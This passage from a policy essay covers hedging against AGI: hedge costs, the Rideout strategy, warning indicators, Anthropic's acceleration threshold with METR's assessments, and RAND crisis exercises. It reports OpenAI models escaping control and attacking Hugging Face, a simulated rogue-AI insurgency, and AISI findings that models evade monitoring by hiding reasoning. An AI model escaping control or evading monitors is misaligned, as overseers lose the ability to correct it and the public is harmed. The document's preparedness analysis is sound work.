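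The new standards also carry risks. In the same week, Anthropic published separate work on the mathematics behind two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The work doesn't break either in practice, but Otto reports that the company is "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. Otto connects the NSA's call with this research, while the later joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI describes the weaknesses they found as unrelated to it. The sensible response is to build systems in which engineers can replace one encryption method with another without shutting anything down. That costs more than switching once, but it also protects against weaknesses discovered later.

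Mosca's inequality also implies that migration is more urgent for some organizations than for others. A shop whose card payment data is of little interest after a month has a much smaller *x* than an intelligence service. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wants faster migration where data is sensitive or systems are critical, and a "measured approach" for most other users.

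Many preparations for AGI don't involve protecting stored secrets, so *x* is zero and only the lead time matters. A long lead time can considerably raise the probability of damage needed for a hedge to break even. Suppose the $2 billion program takes three years to build and does nothing until it is finished. If officials count only the next five years, and the damage is equally likely in each, three fifths of the probability falls before the program is ready. The total probability over the five years would then have to be 20 percent, instead of 8, for the program to break even.

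### The costs of hedging too early

The most obvious drawback of starting early is the expense. If a program becomes obsolete after five years, a government would have to buy it four times to cover the next 20 years, so a $2 billion hedge would cost $8 billion. This matters especially for programs built around particular chips or AI models, which age quickly.

Officials can also lose credibility. In 1976, after a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population. It vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. Some people developed a rare form of paralysis after the injection, and the government stopped the campaign in December. Some experts had suggested stockpiling the vaccine and giving it only if the virus spread. That would have kept most of the protection while avoiding much of the harm if the virus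 didn't spread.

Officials can lose credibility even when their estimates are sound. Suppose an agency correctly believes that AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each of the next five years, and requests emergency funding every year. The chance that AGI will not arrive in those five years is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. The agency will therefore probably seem to have raised false alarms, and legislators may cut its budget just when AGI is getting close. It can reduce this risk by publishing its probability at the start and explaining how often it expects the money to go unused.

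Publishing a probability won't help if the early hedge does damage, as the vaccine did, so officials have a better case for buying equipment, training people and drafting laws early than for using emergency powers early.

### Riding out the race

The hedges so far protect against AGI arriving soon. Frelinger and Mueller propose another, AGI Rideout, to protect against the race to build it. They think an all-out race is dangerous because it rests on the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Even if that belief is false, a government that fears its rival will get there first may cut corners, sabotage the rival's data centers, or even start a war.

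A RAND exercise on AGI gives some support for this concern. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favored a more aggressive response, which would have required the US government to bypass its usual procedures. Real leaders might be more or less careful than participants in a simulation.

The name comes from nuclear strategy. A country whose missiles an enemy could destroy on the ground has to launch them quickly in a crisis or risk losing them. If it can ride out an attack and still retaliate, for instance because some of its missiles are on submarines, it can wait, and its enemy has less to gain by attacking. Frelinger and Mueller want something similar for AI. The United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple and learn to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly. It would then have less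 reason to panic if China pulled ahead, and China would have less to gain from an attack.

Rideout helps if the case for racing turns out to be wrong. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog critique of the strategy, lists five assumptions behind a sprint to AGI: the United States gets there first, the advantages come quickly, rivals don't attack beforehand, the lead lasts, and society can cope with the disruption. If each has an 80 percent chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. They probably aren't independent, so the real figure could be higher, but a country that relies entirely on a sprint still needs several assumptions to hold at once.

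Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout relies mostly on protecting AGI projects from attack, and doesn't propose to win the race or slow it down. Mueller had earlier sorted the ways of preventing such attacks into three groups in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A state can protect its facilities so that an attack would fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer rivals benefits such as transparency or shared technology. Relying on protection makes sense because much of the likely sabotage would be covert. It is hard to threaten retaliation against an attacker nobody can identify, but protection works regardless of who the attacker is.

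Rideout also avoids the main threat-based alternative, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate through AI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that governments consider rules for such sabotage and retaliation. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, rejects MAIM, arguing that neither the US nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious level of progress at which an attack should begin. Rideout doesn't require officials to identify such a level.

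The *Analytical Evaluation Report* describes how Frelinger and Mueller would carry out the strategy. A new Strategic AI Response Agency would develop countermeasures, and a National Intelligence Center for AI would watch for dangerous military uses. Both would coordinate through the Pentagon's existing Strategic Capabilities Office. The blog doubts that new agencies would make the government faster, since they often add meetings and disputes over who is responsible. It also finds it contradictory to doubt that spies could detect a rival nearing AGI but expect them to detect new AI weapons in time. This second objection seems only partly right. A weapon usually needs testing and production, which leave more traces than a better model does, but an AI-designed cyberattack might leave hardly any.

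Cost is a more serious problem. According to the blog, Frelinger and Mueller call their strategy "relatively low-cost", but protecting, duplicating and dispersing data centers could be expensive. If it added 10 percent to the $320 billion that four large American technology companies expected to invest in AI in 2025, it would cost $32 billion a year. If the worst outcome is a war that costs $10 trillion, the strategy would break even by lowering the annual chance of that war by about a third of a percentage point. That might well be achievable, but nobody can measure so small a change.

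Beijing might also misread the strategy. If the United States suddenly began hardening its data centers and protecting its scientists, Chinese officials could conclude that Washington expected a war or was preparing to start one. Missile defense raised a similar problem during the Cold War, because a country that could shoot down incoming missiles might feel freer to attack. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy would be safer if the United States protected its own facilities without threatening China's, and told China in advance what it was doing.

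A calmer race may not be safer. Sarah Kreps argues in the 2025 volume that most of the danger lies in the period before AGI, when each side has to guess what the other can do, and that a faster, more open race would shorten that period. If Rideout makes governments comfortable with prolonged uncertainty, it could give them more time to miscalculate. But Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed, and governments rushing to beat each other tend to keep secrets. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, argues that speed causes disasters because companies cut corners on safety. Rideout might relieve some of the pressure to move fast, but it doesn't limit the pace, so it would only indirectly reduce the risk of misaligned AI.

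The most serious objection to rideout is that the first-mover advantage might be real. In a mathematical model of the race from RAND, each country weighs that advantage against the risks of accelerating. Rideout is supposed to make the advantage look smaller, but if the advantage is large and permanent, a country that follows the strategy could survive the race and still lose. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a way to distinguish leads that fade from leads that reinforce themselves. If AGI made one of two equal economies grow by 30 percent a year and the other by 10, the first would be more than five times as large after ten years, a gap that sturdier data centers wouldn't close.

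The political scientist James Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would let a country destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, because the rival could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably and keep critical systems off networks, and the attacker could never test its plan for real. Even a much richer China could not then safely invade the United States. If Fearon is right, Rideout has a good chance of protecting the United States from conquest, but the country would need a separate economic strategy to avoid falling far behind.

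## Indicators and warning lists

A government that waits for a warning before hedging has to know what the warning would look like, who would notice it and what should happen next. Intelligence agencies keep warning lists for this purpose. During the Cold War, Western analysts listed the steps the Soviet Union would probably take before an attack, such as calling up reservists, and kept checking which it had taken.

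### Making a list

To write a warning list for AGI, analysts take one scenario from a set and work out how the world would look a year or two before its main events. In a scenario where AI takes over most AI research, at least one company's models would probably improve early on faster than its hiring and chip purchases could explain. The company might also keep its best models to itself for longer, because they would be worth more as researchers than as products.

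The analysts then need an observable indicator. An outsider can't see how much of a company's research is done by AI, but the company knows when most of its employees got access to a new model, and the date the model went on sale is public. A growing gap between those dates would be a sign that AI is doing more of the research. One office, perhaps CAISI, would collect the dates from each leading company. Officials would also agree on a trigger. For example, if the gap passed six months, government testers would start work inside the company within a week.

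Cynthia Grabo, a career US warning analyst, wrote a classified handbook on warning lists in the 1970s and published a shorter version, *Anticipating Surprise*, in 2002. Her lists drew on historical precedent, an opponent's military doctrine and its behavior in recent crises. Nobody has built AGI before, so analysts have little of this evidence and must rely on scenarios. Scenarios are therefore more useful for warning lists than for no-regret actions.

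A good indicator has to pass four tests:

- **It separates worlds.** Rising investment in AI does this badly, because investors would pour in money before a superintelligence and also before a crash.
- **It comes early enough.** A company's announcement that it has built AGI would separate the worlds very well, but too late for most preparations.
- **Someone can observe it**, legally and at a reasonable cost.
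- **It is hard to fake or hide.** A new power station is better evidence of a government's plans than a speech, because a speech costs almost nothing.

Few signs do well on all four. The clearest tend to come late, and many of the earliest appear only in a company's internal records.

### What a sign is worth

Suppose officials think there is a 20 percent chance of fast AI progress. They are watching for a sign that would appear in 70 percent of fast worlds and 20 percent of slow ones. Out of 100 possible worlds, 20 are fast, and 14 of those show the sign. Of the 80 slow worlds, 16 show it. Since 14 of the 30 worlds with the sign are fast, seeing it should raise the officials' estimate of fast progress to about 47 percent.

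Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign in a fast world ÷ chance in a slow world)

= (20 ÷ 80) × (70 ÷ 20) = 0.875.

Odds of 0.875 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 47 percent. The ratio on the right, here 3.5, measures how well the sign distinguishes between the worlds. If a second sign with the same ratio appears for unrelated reasons, the odds rise to 0.875 × 3.5, or about 3.06, and the probability rises to about 75 percent.

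Signs often share a cause, though. Scores on two coding tests might both jump because a developer trained its model on similar problems. Once the first score has jumped, the second might also jump in 95 percent of fast worlds and 90 percent of slow ones. The second jump then raises the probability of a fast world only from 47 to 48 percent. An analyst who treated the two scores as independent would wrongly report 75 percent.

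A missing sign is also evidence, but only if someone looked for it. If officials look carefully and don't find it, 6 fast worlds and 64 slow ones remain, so the probability of fast progress falls from 20 percent to about 9 percent.

Officials can use these results to set triggers. A measure that breaks even at a 10 percent chance of fast progress should already be under way. One that breaks even at 40 percent should start when the first sign appears, and one that breaks even at 70 percent should wait for a second, independent sign. Officials who wait for both signs act in only 49 percent of worlds where progress is fast, but they also act mistakenly in only 4 percent of worlds where it is slow. Acting on either sign raises those figures to 91 and 36 percent, which suits measures that are cheap and easy to reverse.

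The 70 and 20 percent are judgments, because there are no past transitions to AGI to measure them from. The calculation is still useful because it forces analysts to estimate how often they would see a sign if their favored theory were wrong.

### The indicators on offer

Most of the indicators in AGI scenario work have no threshold, and some have no owner.

| Indicator | Source | Who would watch it | Threshold |
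|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress at the frontier | Sullivan and Feldman | Intelligence agencies | None |
| Speed at which others reproduce new capabilities | Sullivan and Feldman | Intelligence agencies | None |
| Shifts in Chinese investment | Sullivan and Feldman | Intelligence agencies | None |
| Whether allies help keep advanced chips from rivals | Pavel and colleagues | Nobody named | None |
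| Critical safety incidents | FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Developers | Any such incident, reported within 72 hours |
| Rate at which models improve | Anthropic's safety policy | Anthropic | Twice the earlier rate, with AI the plausible cause |

Sullivan and Feldman want senior officials to be ready to recommend changes when a different world begins to look most likely, which implies a rule for when to act. In the example above, the first sign raises the chance of fast progress from 20 to 47 percent, so slow progress is still more likely. Under this rule, officials would not recommend changes, even though the expected benefit of a hedge against fast progress would have more than doubled.

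Sullivan and Feldman's second axis is how easily rivals catch up, and tracking it requires knowing how they catch up as well as how long they take. If China catches up by developing its own chips and the systems around them, Sullivan and Feldman expect American chip controls to become essentially useless. If it catches up through theft or distillation, the controls could still delay China somewhat. An agency that reported only that a Chinese model had matched an American one after eight months would leave out how China did it, which is what officials would most need to know.

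China's strategy is the easiest of the three to misread. In scenarios where China isn't racing, Sullivan and Feldman expect it to still release a large model occasionally, partly to spur the United States into focusing on the frontier. They also warn that China could race in secret. Whether China releases an impressive model in a given year is therefore weak evidence of whether it is racing. Electricity use and chip purchases are probably better signs because they are harder to fake. Even these could conflict, since different Chinese institutions may be following different plans.

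### Acceleration at Anthropic

Of the thresholds in the table, only Anthropic's has both a number and someone responsible for measuring it. It comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI's automation of that research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Including expected progress is good design, because Anthropic doesn't have to wait until the change is complete. But the policy binds only Anthropic, so no government has to act when the threshold is met.

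The evidence became public slowly. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of how staff used the models showed little about the overall risk. The February report also relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in a private version, Anthropic gave a best estimate of just under two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

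In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, the public learned of it almost four months late.

Anthropic made three statements about its threshold in early November. In the prospectus for its share sale, published the same week as METR's review, it told investors that it might imminently meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the other two. In a document dated November 9, the company said that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On November 10 it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it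 expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But an official whose trigger was "Anthropic meets its threshold" could reasonably have read the November 9 document and taken no action.

The main outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff examined internal data from mid-August to late October and held about fifteen interviews. Most of the staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

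Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an estimate based partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. For Anthropic's models, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also account for part of the apparent speed-up.

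The index distinguishes a fast world from a slow one only moderately well. METR also drew on evidence that Anthropic removed from the published report, and that evidence may be a better indicator. METR thinks AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up but calls this judgment very uncertain.

An intelligence agency watching from outside would probably have missed the acceleration in AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at public models could have argued for a single jump, at Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration was clear only in data that included models Anthropic was using internally. Counting chips wouldn't have helped much either, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

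A speed-up in researchers' work may be an earlier sign than a doubling of overall progress. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally and hadn't seen the unredacted report, argues that researchers must work much more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, researchers' work must speed up by the square of that, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra puts the speed-up needed today at about ten times, because the easy ideas have gone.

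By this reasoning, an agency that tracked how fast researchers work would have had a warning well before overall progress doubled. But researchers' speed is hard to measure. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and a quick experiment can still produce nothing useful.

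Testing the models directly is also becoming less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Once a model can complete almost every task in a test, its score can barely rise further, so a trigger based on that score could stop working just when officials needed it.

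### Signs that companies control

METR's report, the index and Anthropic's announcement to investors all rest largely on Anthropic's internal data, so they are closer to one warning sign than to three independent ones.

Evidence from a second company would be a better check, but Google's public statements are hard to reconcile. In October, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. In an interview that The News International published on November 29, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in recent gains. Google's research may have changed during the autumn, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant something looser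 than the October report did, and an official who sees only public statements can't tell which.

Even if the October finding still holds, it isn't strong evidence of slow AI progress. Progress could become very fast even if only one company sped up, so officials should expect some companies to lack the warning sign in fast scenarios too.

Chan and Huamani (2026) observe in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that details about AI and its risks have come mainly from the companies themselves. The companies have reasons to slant what they disclose, such as wanting to appear to be advancing quickly before they sell shares, or to appear safe when they fear regulation. METR's assessment is more credible because METR took no payment from Anthropic and controlled its own conclusions. But Anthropic could decline individual requests for data, and it redacted most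 of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. This is a reasonable argument against publishing it, but a weak one against showing it to a government office that can keep secrets. Congress could subpoena the evidence, as Mowshowitz recommends. Fist and colleagues want to place CAISI staff inside the leading companies, and those staff could collect it routinely. That seems better than learning of a threshold from a prospectus.

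For misalignment scenarios, some of the most useful evidence comes from monitoring AI agents at work. The monitor is often another AI, which reviews an agent's actions and written reasoning and tries to stop it before it does harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, reported on December 2 that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that some of these properties are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

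These findings are themselves a warning, and they also make the absence of other warnings less reassuring. Suppose officials think there is a 20 percent chance that a company's AI agents are misbehaving, and the company's monitors would catch such behavior 90 percent of the time and never raise false alarms. If the monitors find nothing, the probability falls to about 2 percent. If they would catch it only half the time, finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 11 percent. An agency that kept assuming a 90 percent detection rate as the monitors got worse would become too confident that the agents were behaving well.

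### Why correct warnings go unused

Better access to data would solve only part of the problem. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter showed that American officials had a good deal of evidence before the Japanese attack in 1941, including decoded diplomatic messages. The useful signals were mixed with many more irrelevant or misleading ones, which she called noise, and it was far easier to tell them apart after the attack.

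Officials also misunderstood warnings that did get through. Ten days before the attack, Washington warned Walter Short, the Army commander in Hawaii, that Japan might take hostile action at any moment. Short thought the main danger was sabotage, so the Army grouped its aircraft close together to make them easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb. Short told Washington about these precautions, and nobody there pointed out the mistake.

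Grabo holds that a warning doesn't exist until policymakers have received it and know they have been warned. By this standard, Anthropic's private August report was evidence of acceleration but not yet a warning to officials who had read only the public version.

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that in the best-known intelligence failures, the crucial mistakes came most often from the leaders who received the analysis, and seldom from the people who collected the information. Leaders have their own theories and little time, and they know that acting on a false alarm is expensive. Betts doubted that reform could remove the problem. If analysts always assume the worst, for instance, they will raise more false alarms and leaders will learn to ignore their warnings.

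Israel's experience in 1973 shows how this can happen. In the spring, when Egypt seemed to be preparing for war, Israel took costly precautions, and no attack came. When Egyptian troops massed again in the autumn, Israeli leaders didn't order a large call-up of reserves until the morning of the attack.

Something similar could happen with AI. Mowshowitz points out that people inside the companies had already been saying publicly that progress was speeding up. METR's finding still surprised many outsiders, who had some excuse because technology companies often exaggerate.

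### What a trigger can fix

If officials agree on a trigger in advance, they don't have to argue during a crisis about whether the evidence justifies acting, when the drawbacks of acting are immediate and the danger is still uncertain. Agreeing on a trigger also means deciding who must act and how. If Washington and General Short had agreed before Pearl Harbor that a war warning meant dispersing aircraft and flying long-range patrols, Short would have been much less likely to misread the warning.

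A numerical threshold still leaves room for dispute. Suppose a government had decided to act when any company's rate of progress doubled. METR's main estimate from the index is 1.9, its overall judgment is about two, and its figure with all developers included is 1.4. Officials could cite whichever number supported the decision they preferred. The government could avoid some of this by naming the measure in advance, appointing an evaluator from outside the company, and deciding how much uncertainty to accept. It might, for example, agree to act once the evaluator sees at least a one-in-three chance that the true rate has doubled. This would also give a company less reason to report 1.97 as "less than two".

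A trigger doesn't help if the danger develops in a way the list doesn't cover. Before the 1973 war, Israeli intelligence believed that Egypt wouldn't attack until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel, such as long-range bombers. Egypt chose a more limited war that didn't require them. A government that had based its AGI trigger on the growth of training compute would have made a similar mistake in 2026. Analysts can reduce this risk by reviewing the list regularly and letting someone raise an alarm when no trigger has been met, though that brings back some of the arguments the trigger was meant to prevent.

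How automatic a trigger should be depends on what it starts. If a false alarm sends inspectors to a company or releases money for cyber defense, the government loses little. If a false alarm starts an attack on a rival's data centers, the government may have begun a war over a measurement error, so someone should check the reading before any attack.

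## Contingency plans and crisis exercises

A trigger does little good if nobody has prepared the action it starts. If government testers had to begin work inside an AI company within a week, but no law gave them access and nobody had hired them, officials would spend that week on problems they could have solved a year earlier.

### Why plans might have to come first

Some RAND researchers expect the US government to make much of its AGI policy during crises. Joel Predd argued this in a 2025 working paper, *Riding the Coming Wave*, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) builds on his argument. AGI's effects could be very large, but nobody can say in advance what form they will take. Smith and colleagues therefore doubt that the government will handle them mainly through policies adopted beforehand. They expect particular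 incidents to force the government to respond, and think it can prepare for those incidents even if it can't predict them.

Chorev and Predd point to three presidents whose plans were disrupted by events. George W. Bush meant to reduce American commitments abroad until the attacks of September 11, 2001. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when revolutions spread across the Arab world. Joe Biden wanted stable relations with Moscow so he could concentrate on China, but Russia invaded Ukraine. Policymakers could see many of the trends behind these events but mostly hadn't planned for the most difficult forms they might take.

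Chorev and Predd chose these cases because a crisis overturned policy in each, so the cases can't show how often that happens. The argument for planning holds even if crises don't decide everything, as long as they are fairly likely and officials in a hurry use whatever drafts they already have. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed within seven weeks of September 11, included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had wanted for years. It is better for critics to have time to read such drafts before a crisis.

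A more serious objection is that a crisis plan works only if there is time to respond. Many players in RAND's simulation of a rogue AI thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread. Other dangers, such as a slow transfer of decisions to systems that nobody fully understands, may never prompt an emergency cabinet meeting. Contingency plans are therefore a poor substitute for prevention, though they could still limit the damage from incidents that officials catch early.

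### What a usable plan contains

Officials may have to use a contingency plan at short notice, so it should specify the event it covers, who has the authority to act, what resources they can use, what steps to take and in what order, and how to end the response.

The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 makes contingency plans and crisis exercises easier to picture. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The immediate consequences were limited, but Booth notes that similar behavior inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. A government might want a plan for that worse case.

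A contingency plan should define the event it covers so that people can check whether it has happened. "A model is running on computers that its developer doesn't control" is a much better definition than the vague "an AI emergency", because engineers can look for evidence of it.

The legal authority to shut down a data center is harder to settle. The Communications Act of 1934 lets a US president close wire communication facilities during a war or a threat of war. Lawyers could argue for days about whether a data center is such a facility, and whether software that no country controls can pose a threat of war. The plan should name the law that officials will use, the person who gives the order and a deputy in case that person can't be reached.

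The capability is whatever is needed to carry out the order. For an order to disconnect data centers, this might be a list of sites, technicians who can physically disconnect them, and backup computers for any hospitals that depend on them.

The order of steps matters because some interfere with others. Cutting the power to a computer destroys the evidence in its memory, but copying the memory first gives a hostile program longer to spread, so planners should decide in advance which takes priority. A call to Beijing to explain why American forces are on alert is also more useful before the Chinese military notices the alert than after.

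The plan also needs conditions for standing down, such as 30 days without any sign of the AI, and a date on which emergency powers expire unless officials renew them. Without an expiry date, these powers can last for decades. The national emergency President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than 40 years later.

### How RAND's exercises work

RAND uses "Day After" exercises to find out what these plans should cover. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes how the format was first used to study nuclear proliferation and later to simulate a crisis over attacks on information systems.

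In the AGI version, 10 to 16 players meet for two hours without preparation. They usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security advisor. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

The exercise has two turns. In turn 1, an expert briefs the players on the crisis. The players ask questions, discuss what the United States should try to achieve, consider courses of action drafted by their fictional staffs, and make a recommendation to the president. In turn 2, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the players repeat these steps. The facilitator then asks them to look back at their earlier decisions. Some groups also "backcast", working out what the country could have done beforehand to prevent or soften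 the crisis.

Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts extract three things from the notes: key issues (the judgments on which the players' decisions depended), capabilities the players wished they had, and playbooks (plans they wished someone had already written). Each can suggest something to do now, such as researching a question, buying equipment or drafting a plan.

Rich Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios soon after the first report on them came out in October 2025. The runs took more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per run. The short format lets RAND hear from many busy people, but each player would get only about nine minutes to speak, even if there were no briefings and the facilitator said nothing.

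### A Chinese program and an American claim

Predd and colleagues report on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. At RAND's usual group size, that means between 60 and 96 players. In turn 1, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In turn 2, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

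The players first had to decide whether to believe these claims. China's deadline assumed that its engineers could do something nobody had done, and the American company had an obvious reason to exaggerate because it was asking for help. The $200 billion wouldn't have been conclusive evidence either, since large American companies were already planning to invest more than that in a single year. Players wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly and to have a framework for working with AI companies before it needed one.

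They also debated what was holding American companies back. Many favored capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some saw opportunities to give AI companies sensitive or even classified data. Sharing that data would be hard to reverse because a company can't easily remove what a model has learned. A spy who stole the model might also get some of the data.

The players' recommendations depended heavily on what they feared most. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Both groups had received the same briefing, but when the scenario forced them to choose, their existing beliefs about AGI strongly influenced their choices.

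Players also disagreed about how long they had to act, partly because they meant different things by AGI. If a contingency plan is written for the event that "a company reaches AGI", the committee could spend the first day of the crisis debating what AGI means.

### A cyberattack with no known author

The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occur around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents acting on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide, have begun taking over factories, and don't communicate with anyone.

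RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with 50 players.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| **All players** | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

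In every run, the players tried to work out who was behind the attack, because their preferred response depended on the answer. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces to head off Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help to lock down networks before the AI spread further.

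Smith and colleagues call these responses mutually exclusive. The conflict seems narrower, because the responses to terrorists and to a rogue AI both involve working with Beijing. The United States can't easily mobilize against China while asking for its help, so the most urgent question is whether China was responsible. Officials could put off deciding between the other suspects for a while.

Some invented scores show when the answer matters. Suppose the committee can confront China, cooperate with it, or do neither and take only basic defensive measures, which all three options include. Confronting China scores 10 if China is responsible and −20 if it isn't. Cooperating scores −10 if China is responsible and 10 if it isn't. The basic measures alone score 3 either way. If *p* is the probability that China is responsible, confrontation is better than the basic measures when

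10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) > 3, or *p* > 77 percent,

and cooperation is better than the basic measures when

−10*p* + 10(1 − *p*) > 3, or *p* < 35 percent.

The committee should stick to the basic measures and keep investigating if it puts the probability between 35 and 77 percent. At 50 percent, learning the truth at once would raise its expected score from 3 to 10. But if the right response lost one point of value for each day of delay, learning the truth after a week, as the players did, would leave the expected score at 3.

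The players therefore wanted the government to invest in attributing AI-enabled attacks quickly. A report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025) describes a similar problem in separate simulations of cyber crises, in which players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was behind an attack.

The attack on Hugging Face suggests a simpler approach to attribution than the players had in mind. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had suffered an unusually automated attack, and it had gone to the local police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21. Developers have records of what their own models did, so requiring them to report an escape immediately, with a phone line staffed day and night, could identify the source faster than studying the victim's computers. This wouldn't help if the model had been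 stolen, if anyone could download it, or if the developer wanted to hide what had happened.

### Testing the players' no-regret responses

Because they didn't know the culprit, the players also looked for responses that would make sense whoever it was. They called these no-regret and named three:

- hardening the cyber defenses of critical infrastructure and of military assets, such as the systems commanders use to communicate
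- isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised
- devising plans to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles

The strict standard requires each of these to pass for every culprit on the list. Another possibility worth adding is that faulty software caused the disruption and there was no attacker.

**Hardening** is useful against China and terrorists, since either might strike again. It also protects systems that a rogue AI hasn't reached, but doesn't remove the AI from those it has already entered. Hardening is harder to justify if the cause is faulty software, because engineers rushing out untested fixes during a crisis could cause further failures. In July 2024, a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In a week, officials can do little more than change passwords, close unnecessary connections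 and install fixes that vendors have already tested, so other hardening is a no-regret action mainly when done before a crisis.

Isolating data centers is most valuable against a rogue AI, but only if it happens early, before the AI has spread to many of them. Suppose copies of the AI are running in 20 data centers, and officials have a 90 percent chance of finding and isolating each one, independent of the others. Their chance of isolating all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. With two data centers, it is 81 percent. Isolating most of the copies might slow the AI down, but it wouldn't end the crisis.

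Disconnecting commercial data centers could backfire if China was responsible for the crisis, because the American military and many hospitals rely on them, and an attacker preparing to move on Taiwan might welcome the disruption. It could also do net harm if faulty software was the cause. Isolating one suspect site with working backups is probably low-regret, but isolating every site that might be compromised is not, and in the first days of a crisis that could mean nearly all of them.

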